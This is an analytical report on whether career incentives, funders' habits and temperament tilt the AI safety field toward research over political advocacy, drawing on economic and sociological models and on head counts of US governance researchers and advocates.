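# Do career incentives and temperament steer people in AI safety towards research and away from action?

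## The claim, its rivals and how they could be told apart

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, whether through misuse or because its makers lose control of it. Part of the field is technical and studies how to train, test and contain AI systems. Another part, AI governance, works on the laws, norms and institutions that shape how companies build and use those systems. People in both parts can study the problem or try to change what governments, companies and the public do about it. Since at least 2022, some people in the field have complained that too much of its effort goes into research and too little into action.

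The head of CeSIA, a French think tank, made the complaint in July 2026 in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. He argues that good safety practices already exist but companies do not apply them. Governments do not force them to, he says, because most of the few hundred officials and advisers who matter have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He blames this on the field giving its status to research and on too few people going to talk to them. He would change US governance work from a reported 3.6 researchers per advocate to about one to one, or perhaps three advocates per researcher. He also tells readers to discount his view because his own think tank does the kind of work he wants more of.

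### Research, action and advocacy

Research means work whose main product is knowledge, such as papers, reports, forecasts, evaluations of AI models and analyses of strategy. For example, a Stanford group built Cybench to measure how well AI models can hack, and testers now run it on new models before release. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an appeal to other donors from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, cites Cybench as an example of money well spent.

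Action means work meant to change what governments, companies or the public do, such as lobbying, press work, drafting bills, or founding and running organisations. One example is the campaign for California's SB 53, the first US state law aimed at making AI development safer, which the careers charity 80,000 Hours describes in its guide *AI safety advocacy*. The governor vetoed Senator Scott Wiener's first, more ambitious bill in 2024. Within about three months, Wiener's office and the groups sponsoring the bill had filed a placeholder for a second attempt. They dropped a requirement for outside audits and limited the new bill to the largest companies, and the governor signed it in September 2025.

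Advocacy is action that tries to persuade decision-makers or the public to adopt a position. Some action is institution-building rather than advocacy. For example, the head of CeSIA also founded ML4Good, which has run more than 20 training bootcamps in ten countries.

Some work is hard to classify as research or action. A researcher might spend four days a week testing AI models and the fifth briefing legislators' staff on the results. She counts as a researcher because her main product is knowledge, but if she uses the fifth day to ask for a particular law, that day is advocacy. If a hundred researchers did this, their advocacy would equal the work of twenty full-time advocates, and a count of job titles would miss it.

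Scenario reports are harder to classify. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a forecast told as a story, and its writers clearly hoped to alarm people as well as inform them. The head of CeSIA praises it as viral communication that reached some of the officials he cares about. Yet he treats *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, as the best plan the research community can produce. If work is classified by its main product, both reports are research, and the interviews and briefings that follow them are advocacy. Classifying the reports by purpose instead would give a different answer and make the field look less tilted towards research.

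### Who employs and funds the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The non-technical figure includes governance researchers, so it doesn't show how many people work on action rather than research. The technical people work at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research, in universities and in government bodies. Many of the governance researchers work at think tanks such as RAND and GovAI. The advocacy employers that 80,000 Hours lists include Encode AI, a youth-led group; Americans for Responsible Innovation; and the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53.

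Outside companies and governments, AI safety depends heavily on philanthropy, most of it from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its money comes mainly from the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses, credits Coefficient Giving with about $400 million of AI safety giving in 2025, roughly 70 per cent of the year's total in the digest, which may count some giving twice. The next largest funder was Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises other donors, with $60 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $35 million from Jaan Tallinn, whose stated priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI, and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, gave about $30 million.

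The digest forecasts much larger sums in 2026: $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million through Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and gave nothing to the field in 2025. Even so, what one funder finds easy or hard to support strongly affects which jobs exist.

### Four alleged causes

Critics of the field blame career safety, funders' habits, fear for reputations and temperament, often in the same paragraph. These are separate explanations, and a person could accept any one without the others.

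On the career-incentives account, someone who could do either job might choose research without disliking action, because research is the safer bet for the same effort. A paper carries its author's name permanently, and other researchers can count its citations. Advocacy has no equivalent measure; as the head of CeSIA puts it, "There is no h-index for minds changed" (the h-index scores researchers by their citations). A bill, as 80,000 Hours warns, may fail at a dozen points before becoming law, and if it passes, several groups will claim part of the credit. Advocacy jobs are also few. *AI safety undervalues founders* makes a similar point about starting organisations: status, pay and access to offices and advisers often go to research roles instead.

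Funders may have their own reasons to prefer research. A failed research grant wastes some money, whereas a failed campaign can make the issue more partisan. The head of CeSIA says funders also treat a second group with the same message as redundant, though in his experience officials are persuaded only after hearing it from several independent people. These preferences affect which organisations get funded, so a would-be lobbyist who does not care about career risk may still find nobody to hire her. Critics cite the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that closed after it failed to win funding, as an example.

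Concern for reputation is another possible explanation. Groups that want a seat in technical and diplomatic meetings fear losing it if they sound like campaigners. The head of CeSIA, who argues for more advocacy, concedes that this fear has a basis and that he feels it himself. But the fear does not obviously push people into research. It could just as easily lead a lobbyist to talk to officials about cyberattacks and never mention extinction, which is still advocacy. The fear therefore explains mild advocacy better than a lack of advocacy.

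The temperament explanation concerns who enters the field. 80,000 Hours writes that AI safety has historically attracted analytical thinkers who gravitate to research. *AI safety undervalues founders* goes further, arguing that the sceptical, risk-averse, theory-minded style that makes a person take AI catastrophe seriously is close to the opposite of the style needed to launch organisations. A field can also admit and keep such people, for instance by building its training around research. 80,000 Hours says AI safety does this, and that advocacy has no established fellowship.

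The incentive explanation is that career safety, funding and reputation reward research more than action, and ordinary people respond to those rewards. The selection explanation is that people in AI safety tend to have a temperament that favours research, so they would lean towards it even if the rewards were equal.

### The rival accounts

The main funder's own explanation is that it chose research on purpose. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that there were few obvious things to do when Open Philanthropy entered the field in 2015. They quote Luke Muehlhauser, its programme director for AI governance, who asked in 2020 whether tighter regulation in the US and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it by handing the lead to states with lower safety standards. They say the organisation paid for academic research, new institutions and training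 because nobody knew the answer. *Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking so far* calls this difficulty "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether reaching a goal would be good or bad.

Some arithmetic shows why this is a serious reason. Suppose a policy would do one unit of good if it helps and one unit of harm if it backfires, and you think it is 60 per cent likely to help and 40 per cent likely to backfire. Pushing for it now is worth 0.6 minus 0.4, or 0.2 units on average. If research could settle the question first, you would push only when the policy helps, which is worth 0.6. Waiting is then better unless the delay has more than a two-in-three chance of making you miss the opportunity to act. But if you are 90 per cent confident, acting now is worth 0.8 and waiting at most 0.9, so even a one-in-eight chance of missing the opportunity makes waiting the worse choice. Much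 of the head of CeSIA's disagreement with the people he criticises is about how confident the field can already be and how likely it is to act too late if it waits. He thinks the field already knows enough and has only a few years.

This explanation also applies only while the caution lasts. Berger and Oehlsen now write that governments can and should use many policy levers immediately. If the earlier caution drove the choice to emphasise research, that emphasis should shrink as the caution does.

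Another defence of the focus on research is comparative advantage. A gifted experimentalist may be a poor lobbyist, in which case neither she nor the field is at fault if she stays in the laboratory. The same reasoning applies to funders. Coefficient Giving argues that policy groups benefit from donors who suit their setting, such as conservative donors for conservative groups and European donors for work on European policy, and that Good Ventures is the wrong backer for some groups. A large funder could therefore sensibly favour research and hope that others pay for advocacy, though whether others did so is a separate question.

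US tax law is another possible explanation. A charity with 501(c)(3) status can offer its donors a tax deduction, but the law caps its lobbying. A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby without limit, but its donors get no deduction. Private foundations face a penalty tax if they spend on lobbying themselves. Deductible donations and foundation money therefore go more easily to research, and some groups keep a separate arm for politics, as the Center for AI Safety does with its Action Fund. But the limits apply only to lobbying, not to press work, pressure on companies or most public campaigning. US tax law also can't explain why so few people in France are meeting policymakers and journalists about these risks. The head of CeSIA guesses there are perhaps five.

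A final rival view is that there is no tilt towards research. Counts by job title miss researchers who also brief legislators, and good lobbying is often invisible, as advocates themselves complain. Super PACs, the US political committees that may spend without limit on elections, already campaign on AI, though the head of CeSIA replies that they aim at voters and rarely reach the officials he has in mind. Even a field with three researchers for every advocate doesn't have too many researchers if the work requires that ratio.

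### Three separate questions

A "tilt" towards research means a higher ratio of research to action than would best reduce risk. A head count shows the actual ratio but not the best one, so it can't establish a tilt by itself.

What caused the field's mix of research and action is a question of history and psychology. Whether that mix is a mistake is a separate question, which depends on whether someone could have done better with the people, money and knowledge available. A field might have fewer advocates than would be ideal and still be right to hire researchers this year, if researchers are the only good applicants.

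People confuse these questions in both directions. Someone who took a research job because it was comfortable may still do the most good there, so a self-serving motive does not show that the choice was wrong. Likewise, a good reason for funding research does not show that funders acted on it. Berger and Oehlsen wrote their account long after the choices it explains. They quote a colleague who voiced the same doubt in 2020, which helps their case, but a funder may hold a sound doubt and also find research proposals more pleasant to read.

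Several causes may also operate at once. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser lists several obstacles to his own grantmaking, including a shortage of people with the right interests and skills and a lack of clarity about which goals would do good. The first is close to the selection explanation, and the second is the deliberate-strategy explanation.

In judging whether the mix is a mistake, the CeSIA head relies on estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent if the world carries on roughly as now and 7 per cent under a strong, enforced international agreement, though he has since raised the second figure to about 19. These estimates suggest how much political will could reduce the risk, but not how much of it one more advocate can produce. In the same post, the CeSIA head reports that ten-minute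 doorstep conversations, which he considers the best-supported method of persuasion, shift attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that advocates must repeat themselves far more, but a sceptic could take the same figure as a reason to stick to research.

Stories don't settle this either. One commenter on *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a thread by an AI researcher, pointed out that a story in which advocacy goes wrong and research succeeds works just as well in reverse, with research moving too slowly and advocacy growing into something like the environmental movement.

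Seeing how people respond when conditions change, especially if funding for advocacy rises sharply, could help tell the explanations apart. Several of them predict that the new advocates would come from outside the field, so it also matters how well researchers do when they switch to advocacy.

| Explanation | If money for advocacy rose sharply | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Career safety | Researchers move only if the new posts also offer security and standing | Many move into insecure, low-status posts |
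| Funders' habits | Groups and applicants appear quickly | Money sits unspent for lack of good proposals |
| Fear for reputation | Groups grow but keep their public message mild | New groups speak bluntly from the start |
| Temperament | Researchers stay put, though the few who switch may do well | Researchers switch in large numbers |
| Deliberate strategy | Staff follow, but funders raise the money only once they trust particular policies | Funders' confidence rises and the mix stays the same |
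| Comparative advantage | Campaigners from other causes fill the posts and outperform researchers who switch | Researchers who switch do as well as the campaigners |
| Legal limits | Growth comes mostly in 501(c)(4) groups | Countries without such limits show the same shortage |
| No tilt | Extra advocates add little that existing staff were not already doing | New advocates keep finding officials nobody had approached |

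## Models of incentives and self-selection in expert work

A field of experts can end up doing too much of one kind of work even if everyone in it is sincere. Economists have traced this to how clearly employers can see results, psychologists to who joins and who leaves, and sociologists to how experts protect their standing. Most of these theories are about companies, schools or scientific disciplines, so they apply to AI safety only by analogy, and each relies on assumptions that may not hold there.

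### Paying for what a funder can see

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a debate over whether to tie schoolteachers' pay to test scores. Opponents of this kind of merit pay argued that teachers would drill the basic skills that tests measure and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom built a general model of a worker with several tasks and an employer who sees each result only with some random error.

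The employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured result. A higher rate draws out more effort, but it also makes the worker's income depend more on luck, and a worker who dislikes risk wants compensation for that. The best rate balances these effects. In the simplest case, a unit of effort on any task is worth 1 to the employer, the measuring errors are unrelated, and work on one task does not make another more tiring. The best rate for each task is then

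1 / (1 + r·c·v)

where r is the worker's dislike of risk, c is how quickly extra effort becomes more costly to her, and v is the variance of the measuring error, or noise.

The formula gives the rate that maximizes the combined gain of employer and worker. A worker paid at rate a works until the burden of one more unit of effort equals the pay for it, which happens at an effort of a/c. The work then produces a/c, and subtracting a²/2c for effort and r·v·a²/2 for risk leaves the combined gain.

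Suppose r and c both equal 1, and a funder values research and advocacy equally. If papers are a fairly accurate signal of effort (v = 0.5), the best rate for research is 1/1.5, or 0.67. If campaign results depend mostly on luck (v = 4), the best rate for advocacy is 1/5, or 0.20. Effort equals the rate when c is 1, so the funder gets 0.67 units of research and 0.20 of advocacy. With perfect measurement, it would pay a rate of 1 for both and get one unit of each. The numbers are illustrative, but under these assumptions the funder gets more than three times as much research as advocacy even though neither the funder nor the worker is biased.

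Raising advocates' rate from 0.20 to the researchers' 0.67 would turn a net gain of 0.10, after effort and risk, into a net loss of 0.44, because advocates' pay would depend so heavily on luck. Better measurement would help. If the funder could cut the noise in measuring advocacy from 4 to 1, perhaps by asking officials whom they had listened to, the best rate would rise to 0.50. There is less advocacy than there would be with perfect measurement, but the funder is not making a mistake given what it can observe.

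Few AI safety groups pay by the paper, so the pay rate in the model has to stand for softer rewards such as renewed grants, promotion and reputation. Holmstrom and Milgrom say their model suits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, where results build up from steady effort. The model fits poorly when a bill fails for two years and then passes. But the argument does not require workers to dislike risk, because the best rate also falls if they can waste effort on making their results look good, as when an advocacy group spends time claiming credit for a law.

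The formula also assumes that research and advocacy do not compete for the same person's time. When they do, the theory can weigh against a tilt. Suppose the researcher who briefs legislators' staff one day a week does so because she thinks it matters, and nobody can measure the briefing. A higher reward for papers would draw her away from it, so in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model the funder should lower that reward. If each extra unit of research crowds out half a unit of briefing, the best rate for research drops from 0.67 to about 0.36. If the two tasks are perfect substitutes for her, the best rate is zero and she should have a flat salary.

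Holmstrom and Milgrom also propose splitting the work into separate jobs. One worker does the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards for results, and another does the rest with weaker rewards. They cite studies of electronics companies, which tended to employ their own sales staff instead of independent agents when managers found it hard to measure what each person sold. By the same logic, advocates should have secure salaried posts rather than short grants that depend on visible wins, since such grants attach strong rewards to a noisy measure.

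This explanation depends on research being easier to judge than advocacy, which there is some reason to doubt. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) coded ten papers on alignment, the technical problem of keeping the goals and behaviour of capable AI systems acceptable to people. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. This was a pilot with one coder, and the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Still, research may be hard to judge even if papers are easy to count. If the noise in judging research were also 4, both tasks would earn 0.20 and the gap would disappear. A funder that still favoured research would then be biased after all, because it would be mistaking the number of papers for their value. So the explanation would fail if informed reviewers, looking back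 at old grants, disagreed about the value of the research as much as about the value of the advocacy.

### Reputation and failing alone

Workers whose pay does not depend on results still have a reason to work hard, because good results now improve their reputations and bring better offers later. Economists call such motives career concerns. Holmstrom modelled them in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, first published in 1982. In his model, nobody knows how talented a young worker is, including the worker. Employers revise their estimate of her talent when they see her output, which also depends on effort and luck.

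Employers revise their estimate of someone's talent less when luck plays a larger part in the output. If talent has a variance of 1 across people and luck adds a variance of v, one result moves the estimate by 1/(1 + v) of the gap between the result and what employers expected. With the same illustrative noise as before, employers close two-thirds of the gap after one research result and one-fifth after one campaign. They would need to see eight campaigns to learn as much as they do from one paper. An able newcomer who wants to be noticed should therefore choose research, even if no funder has set out to reward it.

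This explains why ambitious people choose research better than it explains why cautious people do. Someone who doubts her ability and fears being judged badly might prefer advocacy, because one failed campaign is weak evidence about her. The usual claim that people choose research because it is safer for their careers needs another reason why failing in advocacy would hurt more than failing in research.

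Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) models managers who decide in turn whether to make an investment. Able managers have useful information about it, the others have only noise, and nobody can tell which managers are able. Able managers tend to reach the same conclusion because they are looking at the same facts, while the others' guesses are scattered. Agreeing with other managers is therefore a sign of ability.

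Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose half of all managers are able. Able managers are right 80 per cent of the time and always agree with one another, while the rest are no better than a coin toss. If observers think each manager acts on his own information, they will judge two managers as follows:

| Outcome | Chance that observers give a manager of being able |
|---|---|
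| Both are right | 65 per cent |
| He alone is right | 53 per cent |
| Both are wrong | 46 per cent |
| He alone is wrong | 13 per cent |

A manager who is right alone ends up with a barely better reputation than one who is wrong along with others. Suppose the second manager's information contradicts the first manager's choice, so that either choice is equally likely to be right. He can expect observers to put the chance that he is an able manager at 56 per cent on average if he copies the first manager, and at 33 per cent if he follows his own information. He therefore has good reason to copy, and if he does, no one else learns what he knew.

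In AI safety, someone who joins the tenth team testing models for dangerous abilities and achieves little has had an ordinary career, but someone who founds an unusual lobbying group that collapses has failed alone. This difference encourages herding, which could favour either research or action. If the field's first prominent people had been campaigners, the same logic would have produced too many campaigners.

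There may be herding inside research too. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, which Coefficient Giving mainly funds, describes a rush into mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the rush misguided and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and of associated grantmakers. But people also follow a crowd because they think it knows something, and then they are copying to learn, not to protect their reputations.

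If career concerns steer people towards research, those with little career left to protect, such as tenured professors, retired officials and people with private fortunes, should do more advocacy than others who share their views about AI. So should people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years, because a reputation that would help them in a decade is worth little to them. If these groups favour research as much as 25-year-olds who worry about their careers, career concerns are probably not the main cause of the preference.

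Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone expecting very capable AI within two years might feel the need to be "kicking into action" instead of writing papers. But the article describes impatient researchers moving from journals to preprints and web forums, where they publish more research. This is weak evidence that they are driven more by a taste for research than by fear for their careers, though people have reputations on forums too.

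### Who joins, who gets in and who stays

When rewards are weak, people's preferences have more influence on what they work on. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point and, within that range, don't mind how they divide their time between tasks. If people do mind, a field that pays flat salaries will get the mix of work its members like.

Benjamin Schneider proposed in *The People Make the Place* (1987) that organisations come to consist of similar people through attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to organisations whose members are like them and whose goals they share. Those organisations admit applicants who seem to fit, and people who fit badly leave sooner. In his model, this can happen even if no one rewards one task over another. Over time the members' shared character shapes how the organisation works, and Schneider warned that such sameness can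 leave it unable to adapt when its surroundings change.

Small differences in who goes on at each stage multiply. Suppose 1,000 people prefer research and 1,000 prefer action, all equally worried about AI. The stages might be applying, winning a place and staying for two years. At each one, 60 per cent of the research-minded people go on, compared with 40 per cent of the action-minded.

| | Research-minded | Action-minded | Ratio |
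|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 to 1 |
| After applying | 600 | 400 | 1.5 to 1 |
| After winning a place | 360 | 160 | 2.25 to 1 |
| After two years | 216 | 64 | about 3.4 to 1 |

The pass rate for research-minded people is only 1.5 times as high at each stage, but over three stages the difference compounds to a factor of 3.375 (1.5³). These pass rates are illustrative, so the model gains no support from being close to the reported 3.6 researchers per advocate in US governance work.

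Nobody in this example has to dislike advocates. A selection panel could sincerely believe it was choosing the strongest applicants, and a research fellowship that judges people by their research would be doing what it had announced. Correcting only one of the three stages would still leave a ratio of 2.25 to 1.

Hiring can also favour people the employer already knows. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his new team, told Transformer that he has to vet strangers himself, whereas "if it's someone I already know, it's just so much easier." This preference applies to acquaintances of any temperament, but if most of a researcher's acquaintances are researchers, it has much the same effect as preferring a research temperament.

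A field can be full of research-minded people without having selected them for that taste. They may have picked it up from colleagues after they joined, which psychologists call socialisation, or the field may have selected for skill, and many skilled analysts happen to like analysis. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to record people's preferences before they entered and then follow those who got in, those who didn't and those who left. Schneider's model would lose support if action-minded people passed each stage at the same rate as everyone else, or if entrants had the same tastes as other people who worry about AI.

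### Protecting the standing of experts

Experts also defend their collective reputation. In a 1983 article, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary work" for scientists' efforts to describe science in ways that set it apart from other activities. He found that scientists did this when they wanted to expand their authority, exclude rivals or protect themselves from outside control.

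One of his cases is John Tyndall, a physicist who promoted science in Victorian Britain and competed with both clergymen and engineers for public support. Tyndall presented science as practical and grounded in facts when he contrasted it with religion, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he contrasted it with engineering. He described the same science in whichever way best served him against each rival.

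An AI safety group might do something similar by calling itself technical and independent and leaving advocacy to others. This could protect its access to officials and companies, which groups that fear sounding like campaigners hope to keep. It could also discourage its staff from asking for particular laws, because each request would weaken the separation from advocacy that gives the group its authority.

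The way people define the field may reinforce the line between research and action. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a simple account on which a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. The paper argues that this account clashes with how people in the field think and talk. The account also covers only research projects, so a lobbying campaign with the same aim would fall outside it. This is weak evidence, because the paper sets out to define a research field and its focus on research is to be expected.

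Boundary work can also change what people call their work without changing the work itself. A think tank may describe a meeting with a senator's staff as education and then ask them to support a bill. Job titles and mission statements would then exaggerate the shortage of advocacy. Gieryn's idea would explain little about the tilt towards research if groups that call themselves neutral lobbied as much as groups that call themselves advocates.

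Research can also be a route to political influence. In a 1992 article, the political scientist Peter Haas described epistemic communities, networks of experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy project. Officials consult these experts when they face a policy problem they don't understand, and the experts' answers shape which policies look sensible. Haas had earlier studied efforts to clean up the Mediterranean, where ecologists won posts in national governments. The countries where they gained the most influence became stronger supporters of pollution control.

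On Haas's account, a field could put most of its people into research in order to change policy, because their knowledge earns them recognition and that gets them invited into ministries. This resembles the deliberate-strategy explanation, except that the experts may already know what they want and gain influence because officials trust them as experts.

This route from research to policy works only if officials feel uncertain, ask for advice and find that the experts broadly agree. AI safety researchers disagree about basic matters, including how likely a catastrophe is. If the head of CeSIA is right that few of the officials who matter have seriously discussed catastrophic risk, more research will not help much unless someone takes it to them.

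### A study of AI safety's own culture

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, apply the idea of an epistemic community to AI safety. Their definition is looser than Haas's because it requires shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, but no common policy project. They ask how the community forms and sustains itself, and examine four of its activities: online community-building through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

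The project began in 2022 at Princeton. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the podcast Overthink, the lead author says her team started by looking at the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. She places her work in the tradition of Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who studied how the builders of expert systems, an earlier kind of AI, understood their own work.

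Ahmed and her colleagues found that several overlapping communities had merged into one. Their members shared an interest in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), the far future and threats to human survival. Forums and career advice bring in newcomers, who then produce research and forecasts for the same readers, so the group's community-building and research strengthen each other. Members have also spread into technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives them lasting influence on public debate about AI.

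Ahmed's description of how people enter the field fits Schneider's model quite well. She told Overthink that many came from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, and some from philosophy and physics. They read the same blogs and the same few books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Some told her they did not consider themselves effective altruists but liked the community. She found most of her interviewees "very earnest", and as a critic of the field she had little reason to flatter them. However, academic background is only a rough guide to temperament, and her description includes no comparison group.

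Money also brought in people who did not share the community's beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the Future Fund sometimes paid for computer science professors to take a break from teaching and do research, and that some of them saw it as just another grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. If so, research funding was enough to attract people whom the community's culture had never selected. The case does not show whether similar grants for advocacy would have worked as well.

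The study cannot measure the tilt towards research, because the team chose to look at forecasting and safety research, both research by definition, to learn how the community produces knowledge. A study of the field's lobbying would have involved other places and other people. Ahmed and her colleagues do list policy advocacy among the ways the community spreads its ideas.

Ahmed and Jacob Metcalf worry that the AI safety community has too much influence. Ahmed told Hendrix that it had been "extraordinarily effective" in the media and in policy. In the same conversation, Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue in which the study appeared, said that nonprofits linked to effective altruism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. He described a well-funded funnel that draws scientists and policy specialists into one ideology. The head of CeSIA, by contrast, thinks too few people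 in the field talk to officials.

Both could be partly right. A congressional fellow is an expert whom a donor has helped place in a legislature, much like the ecologists in Haas's Mediterranean ministries, and she may have considerable influence without ever campaigning. Public campaigning seems to have fared worse with funders. Ahmed told Overthink that the people who want to halt AI development until proper safeguards exist are not particularly well funded. Funders may therefore have favoured the kinds of action that look most like expert work. Sociologists look for the same pattern when foundations fund social movements.

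If the AI safety community's culture caused its balance of research and action, people who enter the field without its forums, reading lists and training should divide their time differently. These newcomers might be career civil servants in government AI offices, or academics who took up the subject after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. If their balance is about the same as the older community's, the cause is probably the work itself, or rewards common to all expert professions.

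## Counts of jobs and training places

In 2025 the man who ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that closed for lack of funding, counted the people working on AI governance in the United States. He found 202.5 full-time equivalents in research and 55.75 in advocacy, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate.

He drew up his list of organisations from what he knew after three years in the field, then sorted their staff by job title using their public websites and some information from LinkedIn. He put researchers, fellows and policy analysts in one group and people in government relations, communications or engagement in the other. He divided managers and support staff between the groups according to what their organisation mostly did, and counted people as half-time if they seemed to spend only part of their week on AI governance.

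He left out government employees, because they are not supposed to push particular policies, and professors with no post at an institute or advocacy group. He also left out technical researchers, people who recruit, raise funds or run conferences, and anyone who would leave all decisions about AI to individual companies. To keep his estimate of researchers cautious, he did not count the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which mostly forecasts trends in AI.

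He has not published the list, because some groups like to be seen as general think tanks and he feared that naming groups would distract from his argument. He offered to show it to people with a specific question. Without the list, readers can check his rules but not how he applied them. He also had a stake in the answer, since most of the field's institutional donors had turned his group down.

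### How far the figure moves

He is confident that the true ratio, by his method, is between three and four. Making different choices moves it slightly above or below that range.

| Change to the count | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Add his own ten staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Add 64 researchers based in the UK | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
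| Allow for researchers' part-time advocacy | 182.25 | 65.9 | 2.8 |
| All three | 239.9 | 79.1 | 3.0 |

He omitted his own staff because he expected them to need jobs in other fields soon. The UK researchers work at GovAI, Apollo Research and the Center on Long-Term Risk. He thinks much of their work applies to US policy, and he knows of no British group of similar size that lobbies Washington. But Apollo's 20 people mainly test AI models, which is technical work that his rules exclude. Without them, the ratio is 4.4.

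The allowance for part-time advocacy assumes that researchers spend a tenth of their time on it and achieve half as much per hour as full-time advocates. He gives reasons for the lower rate but no measurements. Full-time advocates repeat the same pitch and see from officials' faces what works. They can also justify an office near the Capitol and a subscription to a database of congressional staff. He suspects that many researchers count posting a paper with recommendations on their own website as advocacy, though hardly any officials read it.

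Both of his assumptions could be wrong without changing his conclusion much. If researchers' advocacy is half as effective as he says, they would have to spend about 48 per cent of their time on it for the two sides to be equal. If it is as effective as a professional's, they would still have to spend 36 per cent. Some think tanks may well have "fellows" who spend two days a week in congressional offices, but it is hard to believe that the average fellow does. So researchers probably outnumber advocates by a wide margin in the organisations he counted.

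### The rest of the field

The worldwide count is less stable. The 2025 estimate of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff rests on a list of organisations that its compiler found partly with an AI search tool. He estimated each organisation's size from its website and gave it a label. Among the 45 non-technical organisations, those labelled research have 161 people, forecasting 20, governance 223, advocacy 79, and watchdog or whistleblower groups 6.

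There are 2.3 researchers per advocate if the research and forecasting labels both count as research, and 5.1 if governance does too. But 85 of the governance staff work for the European AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute or its American counterpart. Officials who write or enforce rules change what companies do, so counting these 85 as action lowers the ratio to 1.9. Some labels are also debatable. Encode AI, which 80,000 Hours lists as an advocacy employer, appears under governance, while the AI Futures Project, whose main products are scenarios, appears under advocacy.

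Adding the 620 current technical staff to the 181 people in research and forecasting makes the ratio ten to one. That is not strong evidence of a tilt, because technical work can reduce risk without lobbying. If a researcher works out how to stop an AI model from deceiving its users, for example, a company can simply adopt her method. The ratio matters only to someone who thinks technical researchers should leave the laboratory, which is a much bolder claim than saying that think tanks should hire more lobbyists.

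The staff numbers are rough as well. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 on the list. Someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence guessed that only a quarter of its 25 people worked on the risks in question. Other readers said the list omitted Chinese institutes and academics who work on safety without calling it that.

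Newer figures don't settle the matter. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run programmes for people entering the field, wrote in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026) that a few hundred people do non-research work and a few thousand do research. That would be several times as many researchers as the 2025 list contains, and the two organisations published no list of their own. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, collected every document she could find on hiring in the field and still wanted a reasonably reliable head count for the year.

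### Should advocates outnumber researchers?

The former head of the Center for AI Policy also argues that the ratio is the wrong way round, because advocacy is the central job and research only supports it. On a building site with a crew of 1,000, he says, it makes sense for one person to survey the land full-time, because 999 builders benefit. It would be crazy in a crew of two, even if the surveyor were brilliant.

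The argument holds up as mathematics. Suppose A advocates and R researchers achieve

A × (1 + b·R)

where b is the proportion by which each researcher makes every advocate more effective. Moving one person from advocacy to research loses 1 + b·R and gains b·A. The best mix is where these are equal, which means that A = R + 1/b. Advocates should then outnumber researchers however useful research is. If each researcher makes every advocate 1 per cent more effective, the 258 people in the American count should divide into 179 advocates and 79 researchers, and they would achieve nearly twice as much as the actual mix does.

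He adds that some research is further from the goal than other research. Passing a law changes companies' incentives directly, and persuading legislators is one step away. Drafting bills, polling and surveying existing law are two steps away, and he would give such work perhaps 10 or 20 per cent of the field. Commenting on other people's proposals is three steps away, and general theory is four. One of his examples of theory is a 73-page RAND paper on whether AI could cause human extinction, which mostly recommends further research. Each extra step means another person has to act before the work has any effect.

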